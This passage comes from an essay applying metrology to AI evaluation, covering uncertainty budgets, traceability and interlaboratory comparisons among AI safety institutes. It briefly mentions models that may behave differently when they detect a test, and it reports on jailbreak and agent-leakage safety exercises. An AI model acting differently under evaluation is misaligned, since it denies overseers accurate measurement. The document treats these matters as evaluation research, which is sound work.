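In an uncertainty budget, the size of the prompt's effect matters more than its statistical significance. Across the three prompts, each model's InterCode scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points. This estimate is rough because three prompts are very few and the teams had picked two of them after trying several on Model E. Including it is still better than leaving the prompt out of the budget, which amounts to assuming that the prompt has no effect.

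The exercise also shows that a single attempt at a task can be misleading. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 57 percent of the InterCode tasks, and Model E in 49 percent. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts but hardly changed between five and ten. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports a similar result for another statistical method, whose estimates from five trials per task closely followed a reference based on 80.

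Prompts have a smaller effect on some benchmarks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four prompts. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found larger effects when they added typos, stray spaces and other changes that did not alter a question's meaning. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in some models' results. That is an upper limit, because the researchers ran each version once and could not separate the effect of the changes from run-to-run variation.

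Grading is simple when the answer is a letter or a hidden code. For longer answers, evaluators increasingly use another language model as the judge, and the judge also makes errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined how much a judge's scores change when it marks the same item again, and attributed 44.7 percent of their variance to this noise. Style also affects the verdicts. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), rewriting the text in an informal style changed about 12 percent of the verdicts from a Llama-family judge, but only around 2 percent of those from a GPT judge.

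Marking each answer several times reduces noise but is often a poor use of money. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three answers to each question from every model and had a panel of three judges mark each answer three times. The models' answers varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as the panel's marks, so the paper concluded that it was better to pay for more answers.

Repeated marking also can't reveal that a judge is consistently too strict or too lenient, so the evaluator has to compare different judges. Messing compared three judges on 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular items and prompts brought the total to 73 percent. The wording of the prompt by itself contributed less than half a percent. On MMLU, which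 needs no judge, the questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance. Because the largest source of error differs so much between benchmarks, an evaluator can't copy a budget from one to another. Messing sensibly recommends a small pilot study to find the largest source for each benchmark.

Comparing judges with one another does not establish which is right, so the evaluator also needs people to check a sample. The percentage of matching verdicts can make a judge look more accurate than it is. In Messing's data, about 94 percent of responses were safe, so a judge that called everything safe would be right about 94 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore use measures of agreement that subtract what chance would produce. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no such measure. Caban chose the papers to illustrate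 particular problems, so the proportion across the field may differ.

### A finished budget

The constructed example can now include uncertainty from the prompt and the grader. Suppose the evaluator used one prompt, and experience with similar tests suggests that another reasonable wording could have moved the score by up to 2.6 points either way. This is a Type B estimate, with a standard uncertainty of 2.6/√3, or 1.5 points.

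To check the grading, experts regrade a random sample of 400 answers. They disagree with the automated judge on 16, where it was too generous on 8 and too strict on 8. These errors cancel, so the score needs no correction, but a different sample might have shown a small imbalance. The standard error of the comparison is √(0.04/400), or 1.0 point. If the judge had been too generous on all 16, the evaluator would have had to lower the score by 4 points. The Guide requires laboratories to correct for errors of known size and direction, and to include in the uncertainty budget only what remains uncertain after the correction.

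| Source of error | Type of estimate | Standard uncertainty (points) | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | A | 1.48 | 2.20 |
| Run-to-run variation, five runs | A | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Wording of the prompt | B | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Grading | A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Combined** | | **2.4** | **5.65** |
| **With coverage factor 2** | | **4.8** | |

The first two rows together make up the 1.55 points calculated earlier. The result is 80 ± 4.8 percent, or roughly 75 to 85. An evaluator who counted only the run-to-run variation would have reported 80 ± 0.9, which would have seemed safely below the developer's threshold of 84 percent, but the full interval just includes that threshold. Real uncertainty budgets can differ from the usual figure by even more. In Messing's studies of safety and political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than those that included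 the judge and the prompt.

The budget also shows where to spend money. If the evaluator wrote another 1,500 questions of the same kind, the contribution from questions and runs would halve, but the prompt and grading terms would not change, so the combined uncertainty would fall only from 2.4 to 2.0 points. The evaluator could get the same improvement at almost no cost by using a different prompt for each of the five runs, which would reduce the prompt term from 1.5 to about 0.7. This assumes that the prompts are reasonably typical and their effects are independent. In Messing's safety example, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. The largest design Messing considered, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 5 percent.

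The evaluator could instead define the measurand as accuracy with one particular prompt. The prompt term would disappear, and the combined uncertainty would be 1.8 points. This is legitimate, and it may be the right choice if every user will use the model with the same prompt. But the result would apply only to that prompt, and a laboratory that used a different one could get a noticeably different score even if neither it nor the evaluator had made a mistake.

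Correlated errors can help when comparing two models. One of the two sensitivities in a difference is negative, so the covariance term reduces the uncertainty. If both models answer the same questions and tend to do worse on the same ones, an unusually easy set of questions raises both scores and mostly cancels in the difference. Miller works through a case in which the correlation between the models' question scores is 0.5 and the variance of the difference falls by a third. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that such paired comparisons can sometimes detect differences several times smaller. The prompt's effect cancels less dependably, because wording affects models differently. A single change of the kind Romanou and colleagues made altered the ranking of models in 63 percent of cases.

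### What a budget cannot contain

Each effect in an uncertainty budget needs an estimated size, based on data or other knowledge. An unrecognised effect makes the result wrong without increasing the stated uncertainty. The Guide accepts this for physical measurements, where laboratories have had a long time to learn what disturbs a balance or a voltmeter. Evaluators of AI models know of at least three effects that may be present but whose size they usually cannot estimate.

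Repeated runs will not reveal a shortfall in elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. If a better setup would have raised the score from 80 to 90 percent, more runs with the poorer setup will not show it. Evaluators can test for particular shortfalls. In the joint exercise, Model E used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts, which suggested that the limit was holding it back. The teams doubled the allowance, and the success rate barely changed. This ruled out the token limit as the explanation, though different tools might still have improved the result.

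In the same exercise, an automated scan of the InterCode transcripts indicated that in about half of the runs the agent had tried to open a file that was missing, corrupted or in the wrong format. The scan also flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks. Some of those tasks may have been impossible as set up. If a model fails an impossible task in all ten attempts, the consistent result can be mistaken for a precise measurement of the model's inability to do the task.

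Contamination can inflate a benchmark score, because a model that was trained on the questions may answer some of them from memory. To estimate the size of this effect, an evaluator needs new questions of the same difficulty. If the model scores 6 points lower on those, the evaluator can use the difference to correct the original score.

Fresh questions do not help if a model behaves differently when tested, because it may detect that they are a test too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends realistic tasks and tools, partly to make a model less likely to detect that it is in a simulation. This may reduce the problem, but it does not measure how much of it remains.

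It is more honest to report these problems separately than to cover them all with a large Type B term, say 15 points. That figure would be a guess, and it would outweigh everything the evaluator had measured. It would also widen the interval in both directions, although poor elicitation only lowers a score and contamination usually raises it. The evaluator can instead give the interval for the stated setup and list which prompts and tools they tried, whether the questions had ever been public, and what checks they made for changed behaviour. Whoever sets the threshold can then add a safety margin for whatever the interval leaves out. The Guide treats such a margin as separate from uncertainty.

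## Tying scores to a common reference

Suppose one laboratory scores a model at 80 ± 5 percent on its chemistry questions, and another scores a second model at 70 ± 4 percent on a different set. Even if both intervals are sound, we can't tell from them which model is better at chemistry, because the second set may be harder. We can compare weights from different bathroom scales because a series of checks connects all the scales to the same kilogram.

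Metrologists call this property traceability. The JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* applies the term *metrological traceability* to a result, not to an instrument or a laboratory. A result is traceable if "a documented unbroken chain of calibrations" relates it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. The reference can be the definition of a unit, a measurement procedure or a measurement standard, and anyone citing it must state when it served as the reference. The *Vocabulary* also cautions that a traceable result may still be mistaken or too uncertain for its purpose.

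### From a blood test to its reference

HbA1c is haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, with glucose attached. Red cells live for months, so the proportion of HbA1c reflects a patient's blood sugar over many weeks, and doctors use it to manage diabetes. A common treatment target is 53 millimoles per mole (mmol/mol), which means that 53 of every 1,000 haemoglobin molecules have glucose attached.

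Weykamp, John and colleagues (2008), in *The IFCC Reference Measurement System for HbA1c*, and Mosca (2017), in *Traceability of HbA1c measurements*, describe the chain behind such a result. From the patient upwards, it runs as follows:

1. The hospital laboratory calibrates its analyser with samples from the manufacturer, each of which has a stated HbA1c value.
2. The manufacturer assigns those values with its own methods, which it calibrates against blood from an international network of reference laboratories. According to NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c*, the network assigns values to eight pools of whole blood each year.
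3. The network laboratories measure the blood with a reference method. An enzyme cuts a short fragment off one end of the haemoglobin's beta chains, and the laboratory measures how many fragments carry glucose.
4. They calibrate that method with mixtures of pure HbA1c and pure glucose-free haemoglobin. The makers weigh the ingredients, so they can calculate the right answer for each mixture.
5. At the top is a definition from the IFCC, the international federation of clinical chemists, which specifies the exact place on the molecule where the glucose has to sit.

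Mosca reproduces an estimate of the combined standard uncertainty at successive levels of the chain. From top to bottom, the values are 0.63, 1.18, 1.67, 1.94 and about 1.95 percent. The uncertainty can only grow, because each level includes the errors of the level above. At 53 mmol/mol, 1.95 percent is about 1 mmol/mol, so the result with a coverage factor of 2 is 53 ± 2 mmol/mol.

Hospital laboratories do worse in practice, even with a complete chain. In a 2015 exercise in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, also in Mosca's material, the standard deviation between laboratories was 4.1 percent. Some manufacturers' analysers read consistently high, by up to 2 mmol/mol on average.

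The network also has to replace its reference mixtures without shifting the scale. It makes a new batch each year and first measures it as if it were an unknown sample. In the second year the batch becomes the calibrator, and in the third the laboratories measure it again to see whether it has changed. One of the first ten batches failed the initial check because the measured value of one mixture differed from its calculated value by 3.6 mmol/mol, above the limit of 1.2.

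### References that behave like real samples

*Preparation and Certification of a New Salvianolic Acid A Reference Material* explains that a certified reference material is a substance that is uniform and stable enough, and whose value is established well enough, for laboratories to calibrate with it. One example is NIST's cholesterol standard, SRM 911c, which a German calibration laboratory used in *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* to establish the cholesterol values of test samples.

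The material also has to be commutable, meaning that the same amount of the substance produces the same response in the reference material as in a routine sample (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025, *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*). A material may be commutable for one pair of methods but not for another.

In a hypothetical example, a fresh blood sample and a freeze-dried one both contain 50 units of some substance. An analyser correctly reads 50 for the fresh blood but only 46 for the freeze-dried sample, because drying has altered it. If the manufacturer calibrates the analyser to read 50 for the freeze-dried sample, every reading will rise by 4 units. Patients who should get a 50 will then get a 54, even though the reference value was correct.

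This happens with real materials. *EurA1c 2021* (2021), a comparison of HbA1c laboratories, had to set different target values for fresh and freeze-dried blood. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* notes that laboratories do not routinely check commutability, although international standards require it.

Where no suitable reference material exists, a manufacturer and a reference laboratory can measure the same panel of patient samples, and the manufacturer can then adjust its method to match the laboratory's results. Panteghini, Braga and colleagues recommend this as a practical alternative in *Optimizing Available Tools for Achieving Result Standardization*, because unprocessed patient samples are commutable by definition.

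### When the procedure is the reference

Some quantities are defined by the procedure used to measure them. In a Rockwell C hardness test, a machine presses a diamond cone into a piece of steel with a small force, adds a much larger one, then removes the added force and measures how much deeper the cone now sits. The hardness is 100 minus one point for every 0.002 millimetres, so a cone that ends up 0.08 millimetres deeper gives a hardness of 60. A different cone or force would give a different number, and neither number would be closer to the steel's "true" hardness. National institutes use carefully built machines to assign hardness values to steel blocks by this procedure, and other laboratories check their own machines with the blocks.

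HbA1c used to be a quantity of this kind. The United States, Japan and Sweden each chose a method, more or less arbitrarily, and standardised on it. For blood at 53 mmol/mol, Weykamp and colleagues found that the three methods read about 7.0, 6.6 and 6.1 percent. An equation converts the reference result to the American one:

US percentage = 0.0915 × (mmol/mol) + 2.15

The fit was very close, so doctors could keep using the old numbers. The comparison also showed that the Japanese scale had drifted down by 0.03 percentage points a year relative to the reference method, while the American scale had not measurably drifted.

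The American percentages were useful well before anyone tied them to a molecule. A large trial had measured patients on that scale and followed them for years, so doctors knew what 7 percent implied for a patient's eyes and kidneys. Results for some hormones still can't practically be tied to an SI unit because the molecule exists in many forms. *Establishment of a WHO Reference Reagent for anti-Mullerian hormone* reports that laboratories have harmonised such tests using agreed materials from the World Health Organization.

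### What could play these parts for AI

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) recounts that land surveyors coined the term "bench mark" for a physical mark from which they measured heights. An AI benchmark is usually not tied to any outside reference, but several candidates exist.

A frozen open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, could serve the same purpose as the steel block. If the agreed score for the model is 62 percent and a laboratory gets 58, something in the laboratory's setup is probably lowering scores. A model available only through its developer's servers is less suitable, because the developer can change or withdraw it.

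The difficulty is commutability, because a correction measured on one model may not suit another. In the International Network's joint testing exercise, an instruction to reason through the problem lowered Model E's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles by 5.5 points, but Model F's by only 0.9. Suppose a laboratory always used that instruction and calibrated with Model E. It would add 5.5 points to Model F's score and leave it 4.6 points too high, whereas the uncorrected score would be only 0.9 points too low. A panel of varied models would be safer, but it would need new models as the old ones fell too far behind those under test.

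A secret bank of questions could serve as the reference material if its keepers had established how hard the questions were. Leaks would degrade it in an awkward way, raising scores only for the models that trained on the leaked questions, whereas spoiled blood tends to give odd readings for everyone.

A standard test procedure would fix the prompt, tools, number of attempts and grading method, as the Rockwell procedure fixes the cone and the forces. This takes little effort, but the procedure has to specify the version of any model used as a judge, or the grading may change without anyone noticing.

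Using human performance as the reference would make scores easier to interpret, but it is a poor fixed point because it depends on who took the test, how long they had and what they were paid. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put human test-takers and AI models on one scale but called this "arguably quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both.

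### A scale built from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-developed common scale. The research organisation Epoch AI built it to compare models over long periods. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* explains that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years. The index therefore combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

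Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI estimates all three together, which is possible because some models have taken both old and new benchmarks. Their results show how much harder the new benchmarks are, so old and new models can share a scale. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if it has at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent.

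The formula does not fix the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, then a record. That is 24 points above GPT-5, a somewhat larger gap than the 20 points between the two anchor models. Epoch AI says the absolute values are meaningless by themselves.

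Putting an ECI back into the formula gives an expected score on a particular benchmark. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes:

| ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

Between 170 and 174 on the index, the expected score rises by 3 points on WeirdML but by less than half a point on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore barely helps distinguish two models at that level, and the index has to rely on harder benchmarks.

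Epoch AI reports a 90 percent interval for each model except the two anchors, whose values are fixed by definition. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an ECI of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

Epoch AI publishes the index's calculation, states its uncertainty and names two reference items, which is more than most benchmarks have. But it refits the whole index each time it adds results, so a model's score can change without anyone retesting the model. Epoch AI may also revisit the reference items. Anyone who quotes 174 should therefore give the date. Some of the underlying scores come from developers' own reports, where the test setup varies and the developer may have picked flattering results.

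The links between benchmarks matter as much as the anchors. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, the internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the two sets of benchmarks.

A high ECI also doesn't show that a model is good enough for a given job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

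### NIST's tests on unseen data

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) builds on the secret question bank. NIST (2026) set out the design in a July road map. A data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it. A model provider submits a model, and NIST runs it on the data in a closed environment, using the same metrics and scoring for every model. Developers never get the data, so they can't train on it.

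NIST intends to publish the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty for each model. Participation is voluntary, and the agency tests models in the order they arrive. It launched the programme with three tests and results from one model. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks over four phases but has not given dates for the phases.

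This design uses only one laboratory, which removes the doubt about whether different laboratories asked equally hard questions. It is much less useful to someone testing a model elsewhere on other questions. In its *FAQs* about the programme, NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, though it thinks the results may generalise to some extent once there are many more tests.

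### Whether a benchmark score can be traceable

Sceptics can object that benchmark scores have no unit. One percentage point is a hundredth of whatever questions the benchmark's makers wrote, and no one has shown that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in ability. Going from 50 to 60 percent may take a much smaller improvement than going from 85 to 95. The ECI has equal steps only if its formula is right, and a different curve could fit the same scores about as well while stretching part of the scale. References can also leak or become unavailable.

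Current practice also supports the sceptics. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* observes that people often design benchmarks without a formal notion of calibration. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that few safety benchmarks attempt traceable calibration, and that only 38 percent ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or social standard. However, the paper uses "calibration" to mean tying scores to real-world harm, which is a harder requirement than the JCGM's and closer to the clinical validation of a blood test.

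Engineers trace Rockwell hardness even though it has the same defects, because they have an agreed procedure and stable reference blocks. It has no unit in nature, and the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* lists it as an ordinal quantity, whose values can be ranked but not meaningfully added or subtracted. Laboratory medicine accepts similar arrangements. *The six traceability models of ISO 17511:2020* (2022), from the field's joint committee on traceability (JCTLM), allows chains that end in an agreed international unit outside the SI, if the chain reproduces that unit consistently.

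I find no flaw in this reply as far as it goes.

A laboratory could trace a model's benchmark accuracy to a named procedure and a dated set of reference models, because the benchmark's questions are fixed. This approach does not work for "chemistry ability" or "safety", which people use to mean something that exists apart from any particular test. Even a perfectly traceable score may be of little use until someone relates it to outcomes, as the American diabetes trial did for HbA1c.

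NIST's own work gives some support to both sides. In its traceability policy, NIST adopts the JCGM's definition, accepts specified references other than its national standards, and leaves other organisations responsible for the traceability of their own results. The policy does not rule out a reference procedure for AI. But NIST's *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)* stresses that the right way to measure a component can change with its context, which is a reason not to use a single scale for everything. The AITE road map includes plans for measurement uncertainties but does not mention traceability.

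AITE could nevertheless become the top of a chain if NIST used the split-sample method from medicine. NIST would score a panel of open-weight models on its secret data. A developer would run the same models on its own questions and fit an equation between the two sets of scores, like the one for HbA1c. The developer could then test a new model in-house and convert its score to NIST's scale.

Suppose the standard uncertainty is 1.5 points for NIST's scores, 2.0 for the equation and 1.8 for the developer's own test, and that a point on one scale is worth about a point on the other. If the errors are independent, the converted score has a standard uncertainty of √(1.5² + 2.0² + 1.8²), or 3.1 points. With a coverage factor of 2, the interval is about ±6 points, which may be enough to detect a large difference between models. But the equation holds only over the range of the panel, and a new frontier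 model may well be stronger than every open-weight model in it.

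## Comparing results between laboratories

Repeated runs cannot reveal an error that a laboratory makes every time, such as software that misreads some of a model's answers. A second laboratory with different staff and software is unlikely to make the same mistake, so comparing the two results can expose it.

In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories test the same item and compare their results. If enough laboratories take part, the comparison shows how much the results of two competent laboratories are likely to differ. A regulator needs to know this before attributing a difference between two laboratories' scores to the models they tested.

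### The design in ISO 5725

The usual design comes from ISO 5725, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The part on the basic experiment, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), distinguishes trueness from precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to the true or accepted value, and precision is how close the results are to one another. Laboratories that all use the same faulty answer key may have excellent precision but poor trueness.

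There are two main measures of precision. Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions. Reproducibility is the agreement between results when different laboratories carry out the same test. An experiment to estimate both runs roughly as follows:

1. A panel of people who know the method writes a protocol detailed enough for every laboratory to do the test in the same way.
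2. The panel recruits laboratories, commonly between 8 and 15. They should be typical of those that will use the method, because a group of specialists could make it look more precise than it is.
3. The organisers send every laboratory identical items. For a chemical test, these might be bottles filled from one well-mixed batch.
4. Each laboratory measures each item several times, with the same operator and equipment and within a short period.
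5. A statistician looks for odd results. Cochran's test picks out a laboratory whose repeated results scatter much more than the others', and Grubbs' tests pick out averages that lie far from the rest. The panel decides what to do about them.

Laboratories can all start from an exact copy of an AI model, but they may not run it the same way. They often store a large model's numbers at reduced precision to save memory, or rent the model from different cloud providers, and either choice can change its answers. The protocol therefore has to specify the precision and the provider as well as the prompt, the length limit and the scoring.

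The analysis treats each result as the sum of three parts:

result = general average + laboratory's bias + random error

If every laboratory does the same number of runs, the statistician can separate the last two parts with three formulas:

repeatability variance = average of the variances within each laboratory

between-laboratory variance = variance of the laboratories' averages − (repeatability variance / runs per laboratory)

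reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

The second formula subtracts the scatter that random error alone would produce between the averages. The repeatability and reproducibility standard deviations are the square roots of the first and third variances, respectively.

Suppose ten laboratories each run a benchmark three times on the same model. The standard deviation within laboratories is 0.6 points, and the ten laboratory averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The between-laboratory variance is 1.5² − 0.6²/3, or 2.13. Adding the within-laboratory variance, 0.6², gives a reproducibility variance of 2.49, which is a standard deviation of about 1.6 points.

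The statistician multiplies the standard deviation by 2.8 to get a limit on the difference between two single results. The factor is 1.96 × √2, rounded, because the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of one result, and 95 percent of differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. In the example, two runs should rarely differ by more than 1.7 points if they come from the same laboratory, or 4.4 points if they come from different laboratories. A gap of 3 points would therefore be a reason to look for a fault only if both runs came from the same laboratory.

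According to the scope of the previous edition, ISO (2019), the method applies to tests that give a single number on a continuous scale. A benchmark score fits well enough because it comes from many answers, but a single pass-or-fail verdict does not. ISO's analysis also allows precision to change with the level of the result. This matters for benchmarks because laboratories' results can vary only slightly for a model that scores close to 100 percent.

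### The 2024 pilot

The first exercise of this kind among the government AI institutes took place in October and November 2024, shortly before the International Network's first meeting. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AISI, 2024) compares results from the AI safety institutes (AISIs) of Singapore, the UK and the US for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The teams met weekly and recorded the settings and prompts they chose. They expected both of the benchmarks below to be too easy to distinguish between good models, but they mainly wanted to learn how to test together.

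One was GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The other was SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, including some questions that the passages do not answer. Its F1 score gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the right one.

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 3.4 |
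| GSM8K, after debugging (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 4.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step. When their scores differed by more than 5 points, the teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to token limits, which cap the length of the model's output, and to parsing, in which software extracts the final answer from the text. A model gets no credit if it runs out of tokens before reaching its answer or if the software fails to find its correct answer. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after correction, with no change in the model's mathematical ability.

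The first set of GSM8K results averages 93.7, so the three deviations are −3.8, 1.1 and 2.7. Their squares sum to 22.9. Dividing by 2 (one less than the number of laboratories) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 3.4. The same calculation on the results after debugging gives 0.9. Because each laboratory published only one score per benchmark, these figures combine differences between laboratories with each laboratory's random error.

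The UK and US results on GSM8K carry ± values of 0.6 and 0.5 points. These match the standard error from the choice of questions, though readers could easily mistake them for repeatability. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so for the UK's accuracy of 94.8 percent, the standard error is √(0.948 × 0.052/1,319), or 0.6 points. The same formula gives 0.5 points for the US score. All three institutes used the same problems, so this error mostly cancels in the differences between their scores. Only repeated runs could have shown how much of the difference between the institutes was due to chance.

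Three laboratories are also far too few for a firm estimate. If results follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for a standard deviation from three results runs from about half the estimate to six times it, so an estimate of 0.9 points is compatible with a true value from 0.5 to 5.5. With ten laboratories, the range would be about 0.6 to 1.6. The fall from 3.4 to 0.9, weak evidence by itself, is convincing because the teams found the fault and could see the effect of correcting it.

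The small remaining gap may be due to the worked examples. Singapore and the US used the same eight, and after debugging they agreed to within 0.2 points. The UK used different examples, and its score was about 1.5 points lower. The teams could have checked this explanation by having the UK rerun the test with the same examples as the other two.

The SQuAD results, by contrast, varied because the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt mattered. Singapore and the UK gave basic instructions, with four worked examples in Singapore's prompt and none in the UK's. The US team had the model reason before answering, gave more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving the prompt. Strictly speaking, the standard deviation of 4.7 does not measure reproducibility, because the laboratories did not run the same test.

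### Comparing graders across languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which Singapore AISI first described in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The exercise tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handled harmful requests acceptably in ten languages. Participants prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards).

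Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. Comparing these runs could have given a limited estimate of reproducibility, but the published analysis concentrates on safeguards and grading. Each institute graded responses in one to three languages, and the organisers compared these grades with a language model's. The grades differed on more than 5 percent of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin.

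The judge's most common error was accepting responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In Japan's results, human graders found 81 of one model's 400 responses to a set of Japanese prompts unacceptable, while the judge found only 41. The judge did not reject any response that the human graders accepted, so nothing offset the 40 it missed, and it put the rate of unacceptable responses at 10 percent instead of 20. For the second model, the judge missed 19 of 30 unacceptable responses, which lowered the rate by about 5 points, so the same correction would not suit both models.

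The comparison between languages is less reliable because the test items were not identical. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy". A prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test copyright infringement, but the Cantonese grader applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired. The graders also differed between languages, so a low score in one language could reflect a stricter grader. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the responses, and the rest came from grading.

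Human graders are also an imperfect reference. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. The Japanese graders could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, and Japan recommended hiding them in future.

In the leakage and fraud part of the third exercise, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tested two models as agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. A separate cybersecurity part used hacking puzzles. Some of the leakage and fraud tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file of draft tweets with a password in one of them. The organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet. Singapore again ran the main tests, once for each model and language, so these results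 are also of little use for assessing repeatability or reproducibility.

Human and automated graders disagreed more than in the second exercise. Disagreement ranged from 15 to 36 percent across languages for one automated judge, with an average of about 23 percent, and from 23 to 41 percent for the other, with an average of about 28 percent. The exercises used different models and tasks, so the rise may not be due entirely to the switch from chat to agents, but an agent does give graders more to disagree about. In one task, the agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one. The human graders recognised the request as malicious, while the judges treated it as harmless. Graders also disagreed about agents that started on a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Human graders usually counted this as a failure, but some judges counted it as a pass.

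Part of the problem was the judge's instructions. France noticed that the prompt asked the judge to identify the type of task, which the organisers already knew, and tried a version without that question. A protocol for several laboratories would need to standardise such instructions as carefully as the test questions, because differences in grading add to the variation between laboratories.

### The Korea–Singapore test

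*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real test of reproducibility for agents. The Korean and Singaporean institutes gave three models 12 office and customer service scenarios, six designed by each institute. In one, the agent has to send meeting notes to another company without revealing that its own side is considering suing that company. Both institutes used the same models, judge and grading criteria, and ran each scenario ten times per model. But each built its own pipeline, the software that runs the agent and its tools.

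The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing:

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Singapore's | B | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Singapore's | C | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Korea's | A | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| Korea's | B | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| Korea's | C | 19.2 | 18.3 |

Five of the six pairs differ by less than 5 points, and the other differs by 23. If the 60 runs behind each of Model B's results on Singapore's scenarios were like independent coin tosses, each percentage would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the 2.8 rule would allow two results to differ by about 18 points. The 23-point difference exceeds even this allowance, which is generous because both institutes used the same scenarios and differences between scenarios should not count as chance.

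Model B was fully safe in nearly all of these runs at both institutes. The gap came from correctness. Model B met every correctness criterion in 58 percent of Singapore's runs but only 35 percent of Korea's. The pipelines differed in several ways that could matter. For example, both used another language model to play the user, but Korea's agent had to call that model as a tool, while Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the user. Baek and colleagues do not isolate the cause of the gap.

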